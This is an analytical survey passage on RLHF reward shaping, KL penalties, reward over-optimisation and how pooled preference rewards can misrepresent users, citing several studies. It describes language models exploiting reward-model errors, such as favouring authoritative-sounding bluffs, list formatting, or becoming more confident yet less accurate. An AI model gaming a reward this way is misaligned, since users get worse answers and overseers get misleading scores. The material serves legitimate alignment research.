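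The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, a collection of Reddit questions. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and public reward models stood in for the user's utility. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 test prompts. Min–max, a simpler transformation, rescales the rewards of the sampled responses to span 0 to B. The win-tie rate is the share of 300 prompts on which GPT-4 scored the shaped method's answer at least as high as the unshaped method's.

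| Model, dataset and method | Base policy | Unshaped | Min–max | Shaped | Win-tie rate against unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen, SHP, CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
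| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

(CD did not improve Llama even with the unshaped reward, so Wang and colleagues left those settings out of the comparison.)

Shaping earned the highest reward in every row, and measures of diversity and coherence barely changed. But the same reward model steered and scored the text, so we cannot tell from these averages whether the text exploited that model's mistakes. The unshaped method could also have earned more reward at a smaller β. Wang and colleagues chose the β at which the unshaped method performed best before its quality began to suffer, and used it for every method. They had tried smaller values and rejected them, which is some evidence that lowering β would not have worked as well as shaping. But they did not measure KL or compare the methods at equal divergence, so this does not settle the question. They also tuned B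 and α for the shaped method, over 15 combinations.

The GPT-4 comparison is more independent, but its win-tie rates count ties as successes, so they are hard to interpret without the number of ties. The shaped method averaged 66.8% against the unshaped one, but two equally good methods that tied on a third of prompts would each score about 67%. GPT-4's verdicts also evidently did not follow the reward closely. In the Llama results on HH-RLHF, the shaped method had the same win-tie rate, 59.3%, against the unshaped method, whose reward averaged 1.87, and against another transformation, whose reward averaged 0.37.

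Wang and colleagues also used one reward model to steer decoding and another to score the responses. Shaping beat the unshaped reward in all three pairings, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06. The smallest gain came from a pair of reward models that disagreed on 40% of comparisons between responses. When they added random noise to the reward that guided Qwen with ARGS, the shaped method scored 3.31 on HH-RLHF and 3.40 on SHP, against 3.14 and 3.31 for the unshaped one. With the larger Gemma-2-27B, the average reward was −6.31 with shaping and −6.80 without. I think these results make it likely that the method improves this kind of decoding, though they are weaker evidence about why.

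When calculating the threshold for their experiments, Wang and colleagues capped exp(B/β) at 2 for numerical stability. The theorem often requires a far larger value, so the cap lowers the threshold towards the base policy's average. In the three-response example, it would fall from 0.557 to 0.338. They compared their threshold with the plain average of the sampled rewards, and theirs did better on SHP, with 3.40 against 3.30 for ARGS and 3.37 against 3.18 for CD. Where the threshold is set therefore seems to matter, but the experiments did not test the optimal threshold.

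They also reduced B on prompts where the sampled responses had similar rewards, to avoid exaggerating small differences. B could not exceed the gap between the highest and lowest sampled rewards for ARGS, or 1.5 times that gap for CD. Under these rules the method could not produce the rewards of 0 and 3 that motivated it. In the political example at β = 1, the expected utility would be at most 1.23 with the ARGS rule, which is no improvement on using the true utility as the reward, and at most 1.33 with the CD rule.

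### Other reasons to transform a reward

Earlier work transformed rewards because it doubted that a learned reward measures utility at all. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's reward. They want the policy to be the base policy conditioned on the response being good, and the tilted policy has that form at β = 1 if the reward is

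ln σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Korbak and colleagues had simply stipulated the likelihood in their Bayesian account. Here it is the chance of winning a particular comparison.

The transformed reward rises almost linearly below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose labellers would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. A user would hardly notice the difference between these responses, and a reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

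Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made the equal-KL comparison that the Stackelberg experiments lack. They trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and for harmlessness at many values of β, and had two separate models judge the results. The transformed reward had a higher win rate than the raw one at every KL distance. It also reduced two tricks that the raw reward encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. The true utility can still be the optimal reward at equal KL, because the raw reward may differ from it. Both steps of the transformation were needed. Subtracting the reference reward alone doesn't change the optimal policy, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

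This method does not offset the base policy's bias, and at a fixed β it can preserve more of that bias than the raw reward does. In the political example at β = 1, with the left-leaning answer as the reference, the transformed rewards differ by only 0.38. The expected utility is 1.14, compared with 1.23 for the raw reward.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that a reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. They use σ(r(y) − r_ref) without the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured each trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the win rate was 0.1% with the unshaped reward, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid, 67.0% with min–max and 70.8% with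 the bounded sigmoid.

The benefit cannot come from the bound limiting the optimal policy. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, so even a reward between 0 and 1 could change the odds between two responses by a factor of e²⁰⁰. They attribute much of the benefit to steadier training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic. They also found little gain when they compared the best point in each training run, so the bounded reward mainly kept a good policy from deteriorating.

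Transforming the reward can also help training reach a good policy sooner. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward can lead to very slow learning if it varies little across the policy's current responses. The same reward may vary a lot for one language model and very little for another, so the best reward for training depends on the model. In the three-response example, the hard threshold raises the variance of the reward under the base policy from 0.12 to 0.21 without widening its range. During training, outcomes that are already likely also supply more of the learning signal and so become likelier still. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) rescales rewards by density to counter this.

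Training with a hard threshold can also reduce the variety of responses. The ideal threshold policy preserves some variety because it keeps the base policy's proportions among the responses above the threshold, but a network that cannot represent that policy may preserve much less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports toy experiments with eight random base models, a binary reward for valid outputs and a KL penalty. As the reward came to dominate the penalty, almost all outputs became valid but their variety nearly disappeared, even though the same simple networks could have stayed much closer to the ideal distribution.

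## The case that errors in the reward defeat the KL penalty

Reshaping the reward to offset the base policy's tendencies helps a user only if the provider knows what that user values. Usually the provider has only a learned score that is wrong in places. Developers keep the KL penalty largely to limit the damage from these errors, but critics argue that it often fails to do so.

Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.7, a good answer with probability 0.299 and a bluff with probability 0.001. The bluff sounds authoritative but is no more useful than the ordinary answer, so the three utilities are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two answers correctly, at 0 and 1, but gives the bluff a 3. The tilted policy then changes with β as follows.

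| KL strength β | Probability of bluff | Expected reward | Expected utility | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0.59 | 1.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 2.81 | 0.09 | 6.04 |

Lowering β helps the user until it reaches about 0.51. Below that, expected reward keeps climbing while expected utility collapses, which is what researchers call over-optimisation. Differentiating the tilted policy shows where it begins:

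dE[u]/d(1/β) = Cov(u, r),

where the covariance runs over the responses that the current policy gives. Weakening the penalty therefore helps for as long as reward and utility still rise together among those responses. In the example the covariance turns negative once expected reward passes 1.

The developer would see little sign of this in its data. Under the base policy the covariance is well above zero, and of 10,000 pairwise comparisons of base-policy responses, only about six would be between the bluff and the good answer.

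### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

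They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence is usually taken to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
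- d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with a and b fitted separately for each method and proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples, and it still held when they went up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Under that formula, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the policy reaches four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning the figure is about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL to get the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method says little about the other.

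Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gold scores for the 6-billion-parameter and 1.2-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

Most of these training runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold reward. This is a problem for the standard objective, whose main mathematical attraction is that it gives the most learned reward for a given divergence. In these experiments, the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.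 Stopping early can also help a lot if the developer knows when the gold reward peaks.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps users. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but the gold reward still rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise.

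DPO and similar methods do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

### How much departure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the utilities of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, they prove that no method can raise expected utility by more than

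s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit s·√(2K) is the gain that the tilted policy would earn with a perfect reward. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about s·√(2 ln n) above average.

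The developer should then let K grow slowly, roughly as ln(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.69 more nats of departure, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by roughly 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less secure than the finding of steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held when they drew labels from the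 Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, and when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the tilted policy.

They did not train any policies and used the gold model to locate each peak. A real developer has no gold model and would have to find the peak with fresh human judgements. The formula gives the rate at which the limit should grow, but not the limit itself, because p is unknown in practice.

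### Errors with heavy tails

The bluff scored only 2 points higher than the good answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few errors are enormous. (Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.) They write the reward as r = u + e, where u is utility and e is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The distribution of r is heavy-tailed if P(r > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t increases, so that exp(ct)·P(r > t) grows without limit for every c > 0.

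Suppose P(r > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. One response in a trillion then has a reward above a million, and the average reward among those responses is two million. Now take a policy that copies the base policy, except that it gives these extreme responses with a total probability of 0.00001. Expected reward rises by 0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 20. The KL cost is about

0.00001 · ln(0.00001/10⁻¹²) − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats,

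where the small subtraction comes from the slightly lower probability of everything else. Going further out makes the bargain better still. With an exponential tail, P(r > t) = exp(−t), no such bargain exists, even for the tilted policy, which buys reward as cheaply as possible.

| Tail of the reward | Change to the policy | Gain in expected reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | probability 10⁻⁵ on rewards above 10⁶ | 20 | 0.00015 |
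| 1/t² | probability 10⁻⁸ on rewards above 10⁹ | 20 | 0.0000002 |
| 1/t² | probability 10⁻⁵ on rewards above 10⁹ | 20,000 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−t) | tilted policy | 20 | 17 |
| exp(−t) | tilted policy | 20,000 | 19,990 |

The general proof follows the same steps. We choose any target gain c and a high threshold t, then raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. Expected reward rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. Since c can be as large as we like, the standard objective has no maximum at any β. The tilted policy does not exist either, because its normalising constant Z, the base policy's average of exp(r/β), is infinite.

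Users gain almost nothing from this. In the first row of the table, the policy differs from the base policy in one response out of 100,000, so if utility lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when utility is light-tailed, the gain in utility approaches zero as the KL divergence does. Unless the rare responses are themselves dangerous, "catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because users are left with roughly the base policy.

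The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL will both grow during training, in which case utility might grow too. They also show that the problem can arise without a KL penalty. Under slightly stronger conditions, when the errors are heavy-tailed, picking at random among responses above a very high reward threshold leaves utility no better than average.

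### Light tails and independent errors

The standard objective does much better when the error has light tails. The tilting factor splits into two parts, exp(r/β) = exp(u/β)·exp(e/β). If the error is independent of utility under the base policy, the second part has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels when we normalise the probabilities. The trained policy then has the same expected utility as it would with a perfect reward at the same β, and weakening the penalty always raises that utility. Kwa and colleagues state that if utility has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

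The cancellation requires the average of exp(e/β) to be finite, which the paper's definition of a light tail does not guarantee. If errors have the exponential tail exp(−t), that average is infinite when β is 1 or less, because each additional nat of KL then raises the reward by about one unit. The result holds at every β only if large errors become rare faster than exponentially, as they do in a normal distribution. Even then, normally distributed errors with the same variance as utility double the KL needed for any given gain in utility.

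Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, to see which kind of tail their rewards have. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly like a bell curve for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

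Sampling rarely finds extreme responses, so they also searched for them with a method for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence it found for Starling was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would raise expected reward by less than 0.03. If rewards followed a bell curve, the tilted policy would gain about five standard deviations for the same divergence.

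This is decent evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for these two models. It is weaker evidence about the theorem's conditions, since 16,000 samples are too few to reveal a one-in-a-trillion response and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Rewards based on real-world outcomes may also behave differently, and Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded with its profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. The theorem would not apply to a bounded reward, but the agent would then have no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

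If tails are light, the failure must come from errors that depend on utility, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this as the likely explanation for the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The errors need not be biased. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies widely for middling responses and not at all for very good or very bad ones. Selecting hard for reward then mostly finds middling responses whose errors happened to raise their scores. The bluff example shows the same problem with bounded rewards. The critics' case therefore doesn't depend on heavy tails, and it is stronger if it doesn't assume them.

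### Correcting one error at a time

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting a reward model that favours bluffs or long answers may only replace one bias with another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a current 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a KL penalty, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without the length penalty, but both changed when it was heaviest.

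| Measure | No length charge | Heaviest length charge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success. The comparison shows that the length penalty caused the damage. It is less clear whether optimisation moved from length to confidence, since a model penalised for length may simply drop its hedges and its working. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalising length discourages hedging. Either way, users get shorter answers that are more confident and more often wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*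 similarly found that a correction for length did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether the correction will work after optimisation. They construct four cases that share the same test responses, true reward and correction, and differ only in the base policy. After optimisation, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first case and succeeds but increases another bias in the second. In the third it increases another bias without improving the true reward, and in the fourth it lowers the true reward without disturbing other biases. Every score computed on the test responses is identical in all four cases, even if the tester can see the true reward.

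The proof assumes that test responses come from a source other than the base policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. If they came from the base policy, a developer who could see the true reward could in principle weight each response by exp(r/β) and calculate the trained policy's utility. In practice, this would require a very large sample. In the bluff example at β = 0.25, a response that appears once in a thousand draws carries 91% of the weight.

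They recommend optimising one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, then comparing the two on several traits, including length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed one bias without increasing another.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

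Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The reward in the bluff example would be very accurate on pairs from the base policy, but it still ruins the trained policy at β = 0.25. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards, which determines how far the policy can move at a given β.

The training experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used one reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its labels, varying how many of the comparisons came from the policy's own responses. A sixth reward ranked every pair correctly but made the gaps between their scores smaller. Its variance over the initial policy's responses was 0.11, compared with 0.63 for the reward model trained only on the policy's own responses, which ranked just 66% of pairs of those responses correctly. The policy trained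 on the perfect ranking improved much more slowly in true reward than policies trained on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on some of those models worked better than training on the true reward itself.

These findings concern the speed of training more than its end result. If a reward ranks responses exactly as utility does, the covariance between the two, Cov(u, r), is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers expected utility. With longer training, the flawed rewards stopped improving results sooner and sometimes made them worse, while training on accurate rewards typically reached a given level of true reward at a lower KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

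The experiments also show that where developers measure accuracy matters. The reward model trained on none of the policy's own responses ranked 76% of pairs correctly on an outside dataset, the best of the five models, but only 59% of pairs from the policy, the worst. Models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

### Allowing for doubt in the reward

Over-optimisation would not occur on average if r(y) were the expected utility of y given all the comparisons collected so far. Any policy the developer built from those comparisons would then have an expected utility equal to its expected reward, so raising one would raise the other. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in their proof. A response unlike anything the labellers had seen would get a score near the average. A network fitted by maximum likelihood does not adjust for missing evidence in this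 way, and several remedies try to add such an adjustment.

One way to do this is to train an ensemble of reward models and check where they disagree. Suppose five models give the bluff scores of 3, 3, 0, 0 and −1. If the reward is the mean score, the bluff gets 1, which ties with the good answer. If it is the lowest score, the bluff gets −1. If it is the mean minus 0.5 times the variance, the bluff gets 1 − 0.5 × 2.8 = −0.4. With either of the last two rewards, the bluff is no longer attractive at any β.

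Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these options in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and small proxies. They also ran versions with 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented over-optimisation with both clean and noisy labels, but taking the mean failed to prevent it with noisy labels.

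With PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. This partly supports the standard objective, since a large enough penalty did stop over-optimisation. But the penalty is a blunt tool, and developers can use much less of it when the reward accounts for possible errors.

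Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If all five models had given the bluff a 3, none of the three options would have lowered its score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several such errors in their ensembles. Varying the pretraining seed, before the models saw any comparisons, worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues did, but it did not eliminate the problem. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both and that developers can add to a single trained reward model.

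For best-of-n sampling, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that picking the top-scoring response can be suboptimal and proposes a pessimistic alternative that keeps the selected responses close to the base policy's distribution. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network does this badly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a penalty proportional to its error, which they call caution, from the reward.

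They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems that have a correct answer, after training the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the accuracy when choosing among 512 responses and, in brackets, the best accuracy at any number of responses.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
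| Reward minus caution | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Caution alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, discounting the reward for uncertainty reduced the loss due to over-optimisation from nearly 8 points to 1.5. On the other two sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward and pick the most familiar-looking response. The discount can limit the harm from a bad reward, but the reward provided no useful information on these problems.

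In the earlier political example, the KL penalty holds back the neutral answer however well the reward model judges it. Caution should penalise that answer very little, because the network's training data, drawn from the base policy's responses, would include plenty of neutral answers, and the network should reproduce their features well. Yu and colleagues tested only problems with a single correct answer, so it is still a guess that this advantage carries over to questions of opinion.

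## The case that one reward misrepresents many users

More comparisons and better reward models can reduce most of the errors described so far, but they cannot remove disagreement between users. A reward that gives each response a single score has to combine users' conflicting preferences. The standard way of fitting a reward model does this with a voting rule called the Borda count, which can rank a response above another that would serve users better on average.

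### What a pooled reward measures

Let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that a randomly chosen user picks y over z, and let μ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. The Borda score of y, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is its average chance of winning:

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from μ.

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by this score, whether or not any single utility function could explain people's choices. Halpern and colleagues, who trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, give a short proof. Suppose each response can have any reward. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) must leave the training loss unchanged, and differentiating the loss turns that condition into

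E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y).

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted reward predicts for y, so the fit matches every response's actual average win rate, though it can mispredict particular pairings. The left side is also the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Under Borda scoring, a response that most people find tolerable can outscore one that many love and some hate. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that this favours bland answers.

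The score also depends on which other responses people see. Suppose 60% of users prefer response X to response Y. Now add a copy of Y with a typo, and suppose everyone who compares the two versions picks the clean one. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, X wins 57% of its comparisons and Y wins 63%, counting a response's match against itself as a tie. Y now has the higher reward, although 60% of users still prefer X to Y. This matters in practice because language models often produce near-copies.

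Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of responses before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority vote. In the typo example, X again ranks first because it beats both versions of Y. But keeping only the majority's choice makes a 51% majority count as much as a 99% one.

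The Borda result determines only the order of the rewards. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two utility functions that rank responses identically can still lead to different KL-regularised policies, because the amount of probability shifted towards the higher-ranked responses depends on the size of the gaps between utilities.

### How much average utility this can cost

Suppose one user in ten gets a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, while the other nine get 0 from A and 0.05 from B. Average utility is 0.10 for A and 0.045 for B, so A is more than twice as good. With a choice sharpness of κ = 5, however, users pick B in 50.7% of comparisons. The fitted reward therefore favours B, and a policy with a weak enough KL penalty gives B every time.

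A's supporters care 20 times as much as B's, but the logistic function flattens out at large differences in utility. Each supporter of A picks A 49 percentage points more often than chance, and each supporter of B picks B 6 points more often, a ratio of only 8. The comparisons would better reflect how much people care if people chose less reliably. At κ = 1, A wins 51.2% of comparisons, because choice probabilities then depart from 50% nearly in proportion to differences in utility.

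Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion. They divide the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility a method delivers, and take the worst case over all user populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get half what they could have had. In the example, the ratio is 2.2.

Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most

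[ (κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ) ]²,

which is about κ²/4 when κ is large, and that it is at least about κ. The guarantee does not get worse as the number of responses grows. In the older theory of voting, where people always choose the option they prefer, Borda's distortion is infinite.

The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between two anonymous models' answers. The top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

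### Why a KL limit can make the loss worse

Without a KL limit, the policy settles on the response with the highest fitted reward, which is seldom terrible. A KL limit can prevent this, so the policy has to choose among the other responses, and the fitted reward may rank those in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues use three kinds of response, a, b and c, to show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ. In their example, a minority of users, a fraction 10/(10 + e^κ), wants only b. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for c, 1/κ for a and 0 for b. At κ = 10, the numbers are as follows.

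| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the minority (1 user in 2,204) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| Chance of beating c | 0.035% | 0.050% | – |
| Share of the responses compared | tiny | tiny | nearly all |
| Share of the base policy | nearly half | nearly half | tiny |

Almost every comparison that includes a or b sets it against c. Both nearly always lose, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters almost always choose it. The fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a. Users prefer a to b in 73% of direct comparisons, but those comparisons are too rare to affect the fit. At κ = 10, this happens only if a and b each make up fewer than about one in 3,100 of the responses compared.

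If the policy can now move up to 1 nat from the base, it can divide probability between a and b in any way, because shifting all of it from a to b uses only 0.69 nats. It cannot put much probability on c, because c is so rare under the base policy. RLHF gives b almost every time, for an average utility of about 0.0005, when it could have given a for an average of 0.10. As the base probability of c approaches zero, the ratio approaches e^κ/(10κ), or about 220.

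That number assumes κ = 10, which means a user picks their least favourite response over their favourite only once in 22,000 comparisons. Real labellers probably misclick more often. At κ = 5, the same construction gives a ratio of only 3. The loss is also large only as a ratio, since users miss out on 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop from 0.10 to 0.0005 is far worse than a drop from 1 to 0.5 when measured by distortion, but someone who cares about total utility would reasonably disagree.

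Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ, if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently. They add that this should worry people who run leaderboards, because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Replacing the reward with a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a scalar reward. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a user is to pick one over the other. The language model is then trained to win a game. Two players each choose a policy within the KL limit, each policy produces a response, and the preference model supplies the probability that the first response beats the second. The Nash policy is the one that does best against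 its toughest permitted opponent:

π_N = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that a response from π beats a response from π′.

The game is symmetric, so the Nash policy π_N wins at least half the time on average against every policy within the limit, including π*, the policy with the highest average utility. This win rate is enough for the argument, so we don't have to know which policy π* is.

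Turning this into a guarantee about utility takes one inequality. Let ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ, the slope of the straight line that joins the logistic curve at 0 to the curve at κ. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ κ · (u/4 − ℓ·v).

If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of ¼, and ℓ is never more than ¼. If u is less than v, the curve lies below the straight line instead. Now let u be a user's utility for a response from π_N and v their utility for a response from π*, and average over users and responses. The left side averages to at least zero because π_N does not lose to π*. Writing U for average utility,

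0 ≤ κ · [U(π_N)/4 − ℓ·U(π*)].

Rearranging gives

U(π*)/U(π_N) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ).

This is the square root of the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit. It holds for any base policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs, provided every pair has some chance of appearing. It also holds for the version with a KL penalty, if that version is compared with policies no further from the base.

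| Choice sharpness κ | How often a user picks their worst response over their best | Nash learning: worst-case distortion | RLHF without a KL limit: worst-case distortion | RLHF with a KL limit: ratio in the three-response construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 | 220 |

(The last column describes one construction, so the worst case with a KL limit may be higher. The construction does not work at κ = 1.)

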